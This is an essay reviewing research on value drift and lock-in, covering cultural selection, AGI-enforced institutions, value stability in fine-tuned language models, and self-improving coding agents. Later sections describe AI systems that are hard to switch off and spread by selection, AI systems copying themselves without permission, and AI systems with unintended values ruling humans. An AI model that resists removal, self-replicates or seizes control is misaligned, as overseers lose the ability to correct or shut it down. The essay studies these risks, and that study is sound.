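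People may also change their values because they hear good arguments. Few slaveholding families died out for lack of children, yet nearly everyone now condemns slavery. Hanson (2024) argues in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* that reason does not drive most of the rapid change in norms. He is probably right that most people adopt their morals from those around them without examining the arguments. But an argument could still have a large effect if it persuaded the few people others copy.

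### What "maladaptive" measures

Hanson calls a value maladaptive if the people who hold it tend to leave fewer descendants in the long run. This doesn't mean the value is bad. Conquest and slavery were adaptive for many societies. One reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asked whether we would be better off if our culture had been frozen in 1500, when most people would have been horrified to learn that women would one day vote.

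Hanson replies in *Our Big Oops* that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through their distant descendants needs their lineage to survive. That is true, but people can also pass on what they care about through students, books and institutions. His reply is strongest when the whole world has too few children, because there are then fewer and fewer people to pass values on to.

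*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. Hanson asks people to look at culture from outside, but he worries about losing liberal values and what our civilisation has built, which are worries from inside it. The critic thinks Hanson could simply say that our culture is dying and that this is bad.

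This seems mostly right, though it leaves out the repeated collapses. Someone who didn't care which culture won could still regret a process that destroys a civilisation every few centuries and makes its successor start again. Hanson's complaint would then be that selection on shared norms has become slow and wasteful, which is weaker than saying it has broken down.

### Whether the world's values are converging

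*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found that countries' average answers had spread further apart on 27 of the 40 questions asked in every round of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. The data covered 406,185 people in 76 countries. If humanity were merging into one culture, national values should have grown more alike.

Countries moved apart most on tolerance and obedience. The spread in views on whether homosexuality can be justified rose by 141 percent. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18 and 49 percent. In general, rich Western countries became much more permissive, while African and Asian countries changed little on average. Most of the divergence happened early. Among 33 countries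 with data for each decade, values differed more in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the differences did not grow significantly further in the 2010s.

In *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, the psychologist Thomas Talhelm suggests that modernisation can strengthen cultural differences, because wealth gives people choices and they choose according to the values they already have. Many people imagine instead that it weakens every traditional culture it reaches. Talhelm's example is China, where growing rice took more cooperation than growing wheat. He estimated how collectivist each province was from census records of divorce, living alone and living with relatives. In 1990 the link between rice farming and collectivism was not statistically significant. By 2020 it was stronger and significant, although far fewer people worked on farms.

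Other evidence suggests convergence. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries close to each other had become more alike. *Migration and Cultural Change*, which uses the same survey up to 2014, found that migration makes the countries it connects more similar, mostly because migrants pass their new country's values on to people in their old one.

These results seriously challenge the idea of a world monoculture, but they don't refute it. Hanson's claim is mainly about elites, while the survey covered ordinary people. Countries can also disagree more about divorce while coming to agree about family size, and birth rates have fallen in Pakistan as well as in Australia. Talhelm himself notes that modernising countries seem to follow similar paths towards more divorce and fewer births. So the world's values may still vary widely, but with less variety in the norms that most affect how many descendants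 people have.

The survey results are also hard to reconcile with the view that moral change comes from argument. Countries moved furthest apart on questions such as abortion and homosexuality, which are among the most argued-about. If good arguments were decisive, they should have brought countries closer together on these questions, unless many people never had a fair chance to hear them.

### Variety within a society

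Hanson is most concerned about variety between societies, but values also vary within them. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend within countries, with disagreement rising in some and falling in others. Galor and colleagues think this internal variety makes societies adaptable. In their theory, inherited culture no longer fits people who migrate or change how they live. Values then change in three ways: they spread between contemporaries, they become more common if they help their holders thrive, and they shift as parents pass them on. A seminar abstract for *Cultural Evolution* describes this last change as a movement towards forms that suit the environment. In Price's equation, the transmission term can therefore contribute to adaptation, so values can improve without any group dying out.

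Galor and colleagues tested the theory with folklore, music, images of common concepts and surveys of values. As they predicted, societies differ more in culture if their ancestors' environments differed more. Societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations are also more culturally diverse today, even though shared surroundings and norms make their members more alike.

An earlier version of the work, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock's *Roots of Cultural Diversity* (2024), indicates the size of the effect. Small groups split off repeatedly as humans spread out of Africa, and each took only part of the existing variety with it. Galor and colleagues therefore expected less cultural diversity further along the route. They compared immigrants' children who were born in the same European countries and so lived under the same institutions. Values varied 27 percent less, relative to the average,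 among those whose ancestral homelands were furthest from East Africa than among those whose homelands were nearest. This doesn't show that biological diversity is the cause, since immigrant parents could have passed on a narrower range of values through teaching alone.

These findings concern tens of thousands of years, so they can't show whether selection has weakened since 1800. But they suggest that a united world would not necessarily run out of variety. *Roots of Cultural Diversity* also cites evidence that most cultural diversity lies within ethnic groups rather than between them.

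### A peaceful and unified world

If the world were at peace under one government, conquest would no longer select values, and if it were also rich, most selection by famine would end too. In the two valleys, the militia would dwindle. This would be no loss in a world without enemies, but a norm of honesty or of raising children could decline in the same way, with no rival society to take over.

Other kinds of selection would continue. People who believe in large families would still have more children, and might pass on both genes and beliefs that favour large families. Preachers, advertisers and celebrities would still compete for followers. To end all selection on values, a government would have to make family size unrelated to belief and stop people from copying some neighbours more than others. That would require far more control than keeping the peace does.

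Peace could leave room for selection between communities. If provinces had different laws on marriage, schooling and work, people could move to the ones they preferred. A province that lost 1 percent of its people every year would shrink by half in about 70 years, without violence. But migration favors places where people like to live, which may not be the places where they have enough children. Hanson would also point out that people have been leaving traditional communities for the monoculture for generations.

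A government might not want such variety. *Paradox of diversity* explains that different cultures give people more ideas to combine but make it harder for them to communicate and coordinate. Vendrov found that most remedies for drift meet similar resistance. People dislike insular sects and are especially intolerant of strange customs in marriage and child-rearing, where Hanson thinks norms need more variety.

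Peace and unity would greatly weaken selection on any norm that law or custom made the same for everyone, though they would not stop the selection of values altogether. Those norms could still change through argument, fashion or the gradual return of older habits, and they might improve. If they became harmful, people would have to notice and correct the mistake themselves, because there would be no better-run society left to displace theirs.

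## Whether values can be held fixed for very long

Even in a united world with no better-run rival, norms could change from within. Many rulers have tried to prevent such change, but none has succeeded for very long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all the work humans can, would remove the main causes of these failures.

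### Why past attempts at permanence failed

Outside rivals have destroyed many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before the Allies defeated it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Rivals can also change a society without conquering it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns during its isolation, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

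When rulers die, power passes to someone who may disagree with them. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But ageing may matter less than this suggests. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, estimated that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because many are overthrown first. A ruler depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can launch a coup or stand aside while others do.

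Written records are an imperfect way to hold values fixed, because they preserve a writer's words but very little of the writer's judgement. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of embryo screening, so later readers have to decide for themselves, and they disagree.

A world government run by machines would have no neighbouring states, no ageing officials and no human soldiers who might desert. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that the instability of past governments is therefore weak evidence about this one. This is reasonable, but such a government could still fail from unknown causes. No government has lasted 10,000 years, let alone a million, so nobody has seen what tends to end governments that old.

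### Three claims about AGI

Finnveden and colleagues make three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists:

1. People could preserve very detailed values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions out of AGI systems that would pursue those values faithfully until something outside stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop.
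3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Finnveden and colleagues make these claims about what is feasible and say much less about how likely it is. They consider the first and third claims solid and the second somewhat less certain. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could survive that long while giving up all growth and discovery. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

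Their definition of lock-in is looser than the one used so far. They count values as locked in once powerful actors are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside a much narrower range than before. By this definition, a ruler has locked in their values if they could change them but almost certainly never will.

### Copies and common causes

The first claim rests on error correction. Suppose an institution stores its founding values on ten computers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of corruption every year. The institution can detect corruption, and once a year it replaces any corrupted copy with a good one. It loses the values only if all ten copies are corrupted in the same year, which has a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. Over a billion years, the risk is about 1 in 100 billion.

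If the institution couldn't detect the damage, it would have to trust the majority of its ten copies. The chance that six or more go wrong in a given year is about 1 in 5 billion, which adds up to 18 percent over a billion years. This is a worst case, since damaged copies would rarely agree with each other, and a few dozen copies would make even this risk negligible. Error correction also works for calculations. The extra hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion steps need about twice as much extra hardware per step as a million do.

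The assumption of independence matters much more. Suppose there is also a one in a million chance each year of something that ruins all ten copies at once, such as a world war or a flaw in software they share. This risk is a hundred trillion times larger than the risk of all ten failing separately, and over a million years it gives a 63 percent chance of losing everything. Ten more copies of the same kind would not reduce this risk. The institution would need copies in distant places, on different kinds of machine, and preferably under keepers who could not all make the same mistake.

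Hanson doubts that perfect copying is enough to keep values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, he points out that software is already immortal, "and it consistently rots". An old program can stop working even if its code is intact, because everything around it has changed. Programmers keep it useful by altering it, which is what someone trying to preserve values wants to avoid. An institution could avoid this by also keeping its surroundings the same, but that is much harder than storing a file.

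### Applying old values to a new world

The same difficulty affects the second claim. Suppose the founders tell an institution to preserve democracy, and centuries later someone makes a million copies of an uploaded mind. Even if the founders' text is perfectly preserved, it doesn't settle whether each copy gets a vote.

Finnveden and colleagues propose storing minds as well as text. These could be uploads of the founders, or AGI systems that had discussed thousands of hard cases with them. When a new question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, tell it what it needed to know, and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means.

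A fresh copy would still have to learn about a world the founders never saw, and what it learned first might affect its answer. The institution could brief many copies in different ways and compare their rulings. It could also give an uninformed copy a fair summary of an informed copy's reasoning, and check whether the uninformed copy would say that the other had broken a rule the uninformed copy never wanted broken. AGI systems that had to learn a lot on the job could work under less experienced supervisors, and the institution could often reset them to an earlier, well-tested state.

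Voting among copies would remove nearly all random errors. If each of eleven judges independently has a 10 percent chance of drifting from the founders' values, a majority goes wrong only about once in 3,400 cases. But the judges are copies of one mind, so an argument that persuades one of them to abandon those values may persuade them all, just as a single world war could ruin every computer.

For this reason, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to hear such arguments. It could choose a safe but mediocre answer to any question its judges couldn't settle, then avoid the subject. It could also halt progress in philosophy and, if necessary, in technology. Even incoherent values could last if nobody was allowed to discover that they were incoherent.

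This makes the second claim much more plausible, but also narrower. An institution that kept learning would always run some risk of its values drifting. If it stopped learning, it could apply those values only to a world it had kept familiar. Finnveden and colleagues also allow that institutions willing to think hard about ethics might all end up with similar values, whatever values they started with. If so, people could lock in many different sets of values only by forbidding some kinds of thought.

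The second claim also requires the AGI systems to start with the intended values, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that enough time and effort would solve this problem. They warn that if it didn't, and people kept building more capable systems anyway, AI systems with other values would probably rule and unmodified humans would lose all control.

### How stable AI systems' values are now

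Recent experiments test a small part of this question by training language models further and checking whether their values change. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that models get most of their values when developers train them on example answers. Later training on widely used collections of preferred and rejected answers hardly changes these values, because the two kinds of answer express similar ones. When the researchers built a collection in which the preferred and rejected answers differed much more in the values they expressed, training on it could override the earlier values.

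Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave versions of one small model different political leanings by training them on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans. They then tried to remove the leanings. More training on example answers, split about evenly between the parties, brought every version back to near balance. Training on balanced pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed the leanings little. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of opinions could restore balance.

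A model's training history also affected how easily its answers could be changed. An intervention called "override" changed only 2 percent of answers from versions that had leaned Republican throughout their training, compared with 58 percent from versions that had been neutral throughout. But one method that altered the models' weights still changed 20 percent of the Republican-leaning group's answers.

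Values can also erode when nobody is trying to change them. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on 3,000 artificial examples of compassion towards animals. The model then scored 60 percent in English on a test of this compassion. Its score fell to 36 percent after training on ordinary helpful answers. After training on programming it scored 65 percent, not significantly different from the original. Reinforcement learning seems to have done more damage. Across all the test's languages, the model scored 15 percent after reinforcement learning for helpfulness and 30 percent after reinforcement learning on programming. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), it is unclear whether values that developers instil by training a model's character survive further reinforcement learning.

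The most encouraging result comes from *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), in which six models repeatedly edited the standing instructions that tell them how to behave, starting from a blank page. Across 54 runs, all six kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity. One GPT-4o run went through 101 versions without losing these values, although the wording kept changing. But Stroganov measured the content of the instructions, not how the models behaved. Each model's weights also stayed the same, so it could restore any value that an earlier version of its instructions had dropped.

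That resembles the resets Finnveden and colleagues propose, and it suggests that an unchanging mind can keep a changing text from drifting. The other experiments suggest that the mind itself may drift when a system learns. Those experiments used small models and mostly measured survey answers and test scores, so they are weak evidence about what an institution could achieve if it designed its AI systems for stability and tested them constantly. For now, though, developers can't assume that a value will survive the next round of training.

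### Staying in power

An institution that stayed true to its values would also have to keep its power. It could give essential jobs to loyal AGI systems, so that no human strike or mutiny could stop it, and keep spare copies of everything it needed around the world. It could also assign an AGI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour, or 88,000 dollars a year. The slowest historical rate that Finnveden and colleagues cite is a sixfold fall in price every decade. At that rate, an AGI system watching one person full-time would cost about 400 dollars a year after three decades.

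They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a comparable rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. They are most uncertain about computer security, because a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

Natural disasters would be a smaller problem for machines than for people. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a natural disaster ends civilisation this century. If the risk stayed at that level, civilisation would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. The greatest danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes is that dust blocks the sun and kills crops, which machines with nuclear power wouldn't need. Unmodified human rulers would still need food, so the institution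 might outlive the people it was meant to serve unless it could feed and shelter them for years.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, doubts that a global totalitarian regime could last. In *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, he asked for a plausible account of how humans could be subject to one for more than a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years. The rulers' descendants would change through mutation and the reshuffling of genes. Their subjects would evolve too, and selection would favour any trait that helped people exploit the regime's weaknesses. Miller thinks an AI that ruled with fixed values would be a "sitting duck" for such adaptations. An AI that also adapted could keep up, but its values would change, so the regime would not be permanent.

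People who replied to Miller suggested several ways values might still be held fixed. Rulers might stop ageing, or take control of who has children. Those who replied also pointed out that animal bodies have suppressed cancerous cells for hundreds of millions of years. An AI might change so much faster than humans evolve that humans could never catch up. Evidence on human evolution supports this last reply, because even strong selection takes centuries to change people noticeably, which would give a watchful regime plenty of time to respond.

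Miller's dilemma also conflates ends with means. A chess program can learn new openings while keeping the goal of winning, and a regime could likewise keep its goals while constantly changing its methods. This works only if learning new methods doesn't change the goals, which is still an open question for AGI systems. Miller's objection is therefore strongest on this point, where the second claim is weakest. It is also stronger against a human dynasty without AGI, because the dynasty would have no fixed copy of its founders to consult.

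Finnveden and colleagues think alien civilisations are the only rival a dominant institution couldn't rule out. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he objects to the word "forever". That is a thousand times as long as unmodified humans would have to rule in the million-year case, so aliens are a reason to doubt eternal lock-in but hardly affect whether lock-in could last a million years.

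Small risks add up over long periods. *Until the stars burn out* calculates that if a locked-in state has a constant chance k of ending each year, it lasts about 1/k years on average. The post puts k between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion, a range it describes as little more than a guess. At the high end, the state would almost certainly end within a million years, while at the low end it would almost certainly last longer than that. The risk comes partly from disasters and partly from the ruling AI, which may end the state on purpose if it finds a better way to achieve its goals.

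### From a short reign to a permanent one

The risk of losing power need not stay constant, because rulers can use the time they have to make their position safer. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A government that is secure for ten years might use them to become secure for the next twenty, and then for the next forty. After 17 such periods it would have ruled for more than a million years. With a 99 percent chance of surviving each period, it would have an 84 percent chance of surviving them all. If its security did not grow and it had a 99 percent chance of surviving each decade, it would have to survive 100,000 decades to last a million years, and would almost certainly fail.

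MacAskill describes several developments that could allow values to be held fixed for very long. The first is the kind of AGI-enforced institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe. He adds that such an institution wouldn't need a world government. Two rival countries could agree that all their military and police AI would obey a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to be sure they would comply.

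Whoever held concentrated power would no longer face pressure from competitors. MacAskill thinks AI might speed up its own development so much that a country with a small lead would soon become far stronger than all the others. A single dictator might still change their mind, but would have little reason to listen to anyone who disagreed.

Settling space could have a similar effect without a dictator. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets it first can keep it. The original division of space would then shape everything that followed, whether it came from a race, an auction or a formula. This could happen early, since MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

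Three other mechanisms could help keep values fixed by changing the people in charge or those they rule. Immortality would remove the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself and filling the government, police and army with his own copies. Rulers who could design new beings could give them values that made rebellion unthinkable, which would also end the moral progress that comes from each generation looking at things afresh. People who could rewrite their own minds might choose unshakeable faith in a religion or party, and a wish never to lose it.

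Hanson replies that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values often change a great deal. Individuals change too, so a thousand-year-old Stalin might not want what he wanted at seventy. MacAskill's case is stronger when the mechanisms work together, because an immortal ruler who could also edit his own mind could undo any change he noticed and disliked.

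Unmodified humans couldn't use most of these last three mechanisms on themselves. They would keep dying and having children who think for themselves, so they would need something outside themselves to hold their values fixed. A million years of unmodified human rule under fixed values would therefore depend mainly on AGI-enforced institutions, and the people in charge would have to obey the institutions they command.

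MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future has even odds of being excellent or worthless. If events this century have a one in three chance of settling which it will be, and otherwise leave the odds even, the expected variance falls by a third. It would also fall by a third if events were certain to shift the odds to about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other.

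He bases this figure on a series of judgements rather than a model: that AGI will probably arrive this century, that it will probably cause very rapid technological progress, that this progress will tend to concentrate power and offer rulers very long lives, and that some of them will try to keep what they have. To support the judgement about when AGI will arrive, he cites forecasts on the site Metaculus, which put the chance at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. To support the one about rulers, he lists purges from the Albigensian Crusade to Pol Pot. The purges are good evidence that rulers want to entrench themselves, but not that they could succeed for millions of years. A reader who thought AGI very likely but doubted that its values could survive centuries of learning might reasonably put the fall at a tenth or less.

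Finnveden and colleagues also make an argument much like Hanson's about permanent governments. If there are states that society can't leave, and each year it has even a small fixed chance of entering one, then lock-in is almost certain eventually.

### When AI follows wishes that change

The AGI systems discussed so far serve fixed values. Many people would prefer AI that does whatever living people want, but this might not produce stability. People's wishes depend partly on what they read, whom they talk to and what their technology can do. Capable AI would influence all of these, so it would help form the wishes it follows.

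Each change in a society's values could be acceptable to everyone alive at the time. But small changes compound, as in Bostrom's example of eudaemonic interests that fade over the generations. If every generation willingly replaced 1 percent of its parents' values, almost none of the original ones would be left after 25,000 years. If people could also edit their genes or brains, values could change much faster. A society drifting this way might eventually adopt values that block further change, such as a creed that forbids doubt, which could lock in values that nobody today would have chosen.

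A good adviser might warn people where their values were heading, and they might ask it to slow the change. But someone would have to decide which changes counted as drift and which as progress, and the values of the generation deciding would already have changed.

The opposite is also possible, because AI that learns from people's past wishes could hold them back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this at Google DeepMind. Everyone in the model has a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a point V in an abstract space, and M is the assistant's picture of those values. A third point, E, stands for the values that would work best in present conditions, and it moves as conditions change. Without friends or random exploration, which the full model includes, one person and their assistant follow two equations:

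dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The first equation gives the rate at which the person's values change. The assistant pulls them towards its picture of the person with strength α, while experience pulls them towards E with strength w. In the second equation, the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. Because it learns from the past, it always pulls the person back towards values they used to hold.

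If E moves at a steady speed v, the person ends up following it at a distance of

v(α + λ)/(λw)

Without the assistant's pull, the distance would be v/w, so the assistant multiplies it by 1 + α/λ. At the default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, the assistant doubles the distance. If α rises to 0.5, the distance is six times v/w. A quicker assistant does less harm because its picture of the person is more up to date.

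People in the model also keep trusting an assistant that has gone out of date along with them, because how much they use it depends on how closely M matches V, not on how well either matches E. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". In one simulation, after conditions changed abruptly, people with strongly influential assistants remained badly adapted and kept relying on them until the run ended 120 steps later.

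Most of these results, which they describe as value lock-in, are delays. In the basic equations, a person following a steadily moving E changes as fast as E does, but with a lag. After a single shock, the person eventually catches up completely. At the default settings, the remaining gap halves about every 14 steps without an assistant. With one, it eventually halves every 32 steps if α is 0.1 and every 89 if α is 0.5. Values become permanently stuck only if the assistant never updates (λ = 0) or if people learn nothing from experience. With a frozen assistant and the default α and w, a person would permanently stay two thirds of the way back towards the old values. An AGI enforcing a fixed constitution would have essentially the same effect.

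The model comes closer to a general halt when society itself responds to what people want. Tomašev and colleagues let institutions adjust towards the population's average values at a rate κ. The steady speed of change then falls from v to

v/(1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

If κ equals w, society changes at half its original speed with no assistants, a third with the default assistants, and a seventh if α is 0.5. This is called "double stagnation" because people hold back institutions, which then give people less reason to change. The speed never reaches zero, but a society that took seven centuries to go through one century's worth of change might look frozen to anyone living in it.

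The proposed remedy is an assistant that pulls less strongly, and updates faster, when people have fallen behind. This works in the model because the assistant can measure how far a person is from E, the set of values that best suits their circumstances. Real people disagree about which values those are, so a real assistant would have to take a side. The model also assumes that E exists and that assistants always pull people towards their own past. An assistant that flattered new opinions, or promoted its developer's opinions, would have a different effect.

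Tomašev and colleagues did not fit the model to data, so it can't predict how fast values will change. But it does show that AI could slow moral change considerably without anyone intending it, as long as people trust assistants that remember them as they used to be. Such a slowdown would be much easier to reverse than an AGI-enforced constitution, since people could redesign the assistants or stop using them. They would first have to notice that they had fallen behind, though.

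## Whether designed minds would evolve by natural selection

Even if fixed institutions or backward-looking assistants stopped people's values from changing, AI systems might keep changing. They already form lineages with heritable traits, though people mostly decide which lineages grow. Hendrycks argues that competition will weaken people's control over that decision, and that the AI systems that spread furthest will be selfish.

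### Why competition might favour selfish machines

Hendrycks's argument has five steps, the first three of which apply the conditions for natural selection to AI:

1. Many AI systems will exist and differ from each other, because companies, armies and private users want systems suited to their own purposes.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt and imitate what works.
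3. Some systems will spread more than others, so natural selection will act on them. It could act fast, since software can go through many generations in the time it takes to raise a child.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own traits at the expense of others.
5. Competition between companies and between states will keep people from correcting this, because anyone who holds back loses to someone who doesn't.

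He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

Selfish behaviour doesn't require a selfish motive. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers then mate again sooner, and a lion doesn't need to know that this spreads his genes. Hendrycks expects something similar with AI systems that are hard to switch off. In a simplified example, half of a company's systems are easy to remove, and the other half are hard to remove because daily operations depend on them. Each year managers retire 20 percent of the easy-to-remove systems and 10 percent of the hard-to-remove ones, and replace them with copies of the systems still running. After ten years, about 76 percent of the systems are hard to remove, although nobody preferred them.

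Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that its usual causes would protect humans. Animals return favours, but machines that did everything better than people would gain little from people's help. Animals also help their relatives. Under a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping when

rb > c

Here b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half, so selection promotes helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the cost. The value of r would be 1 for two exact copies of an AI system and about zero for a human and an AI, so this kind of selection would lead machines to favour each other.

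### Whether AI development is more like breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, offspring inherit traits from one or two parents and differ from them only slightly, and nobody plans which offspring will succeed.

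AI development differs in all these ways. Engineers borrow ideas from rival companies, so lineages mix. They also make large changes at once and can partly predict the effects. Most importantly, people with foresight choose which systems to keep.

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI will undergo selection in a broad sense that includes dog breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for selection without a breeder. Dogs descend from wolves by a process that meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

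This is a strong objection to the claim that selfishness is the default, but it is not very reassuring. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have also bred dogs to fight, and that an army might select the AI systems that are best at killing. They call a system domesticated if people control its reproduction, whether or not it is safe. The result of domestication depends on what the breeders want, and competing companies may want something different from the governments that oversee them.

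They reply that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. But they concede that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor can, and that engineers understand its workings much less well. Plant breeders also had a poor understanding of what they were working with before anyone knew about genes, and some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. A poisonous potato is fairly easy to notice, but people may never find out that an AI system has misled them, in which case buyers can't punish the fault.

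### How AI could go feral

House cats are only partly domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's standard, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed freely are feral. AI systems would be feral if they copied themselves without permission, a danger Heylighen also warns about.

Feral AI systems would evolve by natural selection if they copied themselves and the copies differed in ways that affected how well they competed for computing power or money. Copying alone would not be enough. Most computer viruses copy themselves but hardly vary, so selection has little to act on. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that natural selection among feral AI systems would be very dangerous.

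*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a similar case in animals, the cancers that spread between dogs, between Tasmanian devils and between shellfish. Each began as an animal's own cells, escaped the controls that keep cells working for the body, and became a separate lineage that has evolved ever since.

Domestication could also end without an escape. Hendrycks expects companies to stop checking AI decisions after months or years in which none needed correcting. If those decisions included which successors to build, people might still formally approve the successors but no longer select them.

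Boudry and Friederich doubt that even feral AI would evolve blindly, because an intelligent system could plan its own successors. This seems right for a single system without rivals. But if several competing lineages planned their successors, each would control its own changes but not which lineage won. Selection would then act on their plans, and could favour the lineages that devoted the fewest resources to preserving their values.

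### Programs that evolve under supervision

Engineers already use variation and selection to improve programs, with people in charge. The best-known such system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator. A language model then writes modified versions of the program, the evaluator scores them, and the better ones become the parents of the next generation. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where applying a 1969 method twice takes 49.

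*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for mathematical objects, instead of evolving the objects directly. The language model only had to design a good search, which ordinary computers could then run cheaply.

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs for other purposes, the system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built in *Darwin Gödel Machine* improves itself. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes changes and tests the results.

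The system begins with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the tools and instructions that let it write and run code. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own test, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new agent then takes the test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

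After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agents had evolved more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a problem and picking the best. Nobody had specified these features. But people had chosen the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the language model inside the agents never changed. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how abilities evolve, but little about how values do.

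Zhang and Hu's team also ran the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the changes, the best score on SWE-bench was 39 percent. When the system always built on the current best agent, it reached 39.7 percent, and when it kept only the latest working agent, it reached 23 percent. The ancestors of the eventual best agent included two that had scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only the top scorer would have discarded them.

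The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to decide what an agent should change about itself. A successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), makes that procedure part of the code that agents can edit, so the method of improvement can evolve too. The system learned to predict whether conferences had accepted AI papers, and its score rose from 0 to 0.71. The starting score is misleading, because the first agent failed to answer in the required format. An existing paper-reviewing system designed by people scored 0.63. The new system's score for designing rewards to train a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37.

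The agents also invented ways of improving, such as keeping a record of which changes had helped. This skill carried over to a new subject. Agents that had evolved on papers and robots went on to produce agents for grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The best of these scored 0.63 after 50 rounds, while the original agent produced nothing that scored above zero in a typical run.

### Whether the novelty lasts

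These systems clearly produce new things for a while, but it is much less clear that they can continue. When the hyperagents had 200 rounds to work on mathematics grading, and could keep changing how they improved, their score reached only 0.64. Agents that started from scratch reached 0.61, which is not significantly worse, so the hyperagents' head start had almost disappeared. Zhang and Zhao's team says that its results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Zhang and Hu's team left open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving in a longer run. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

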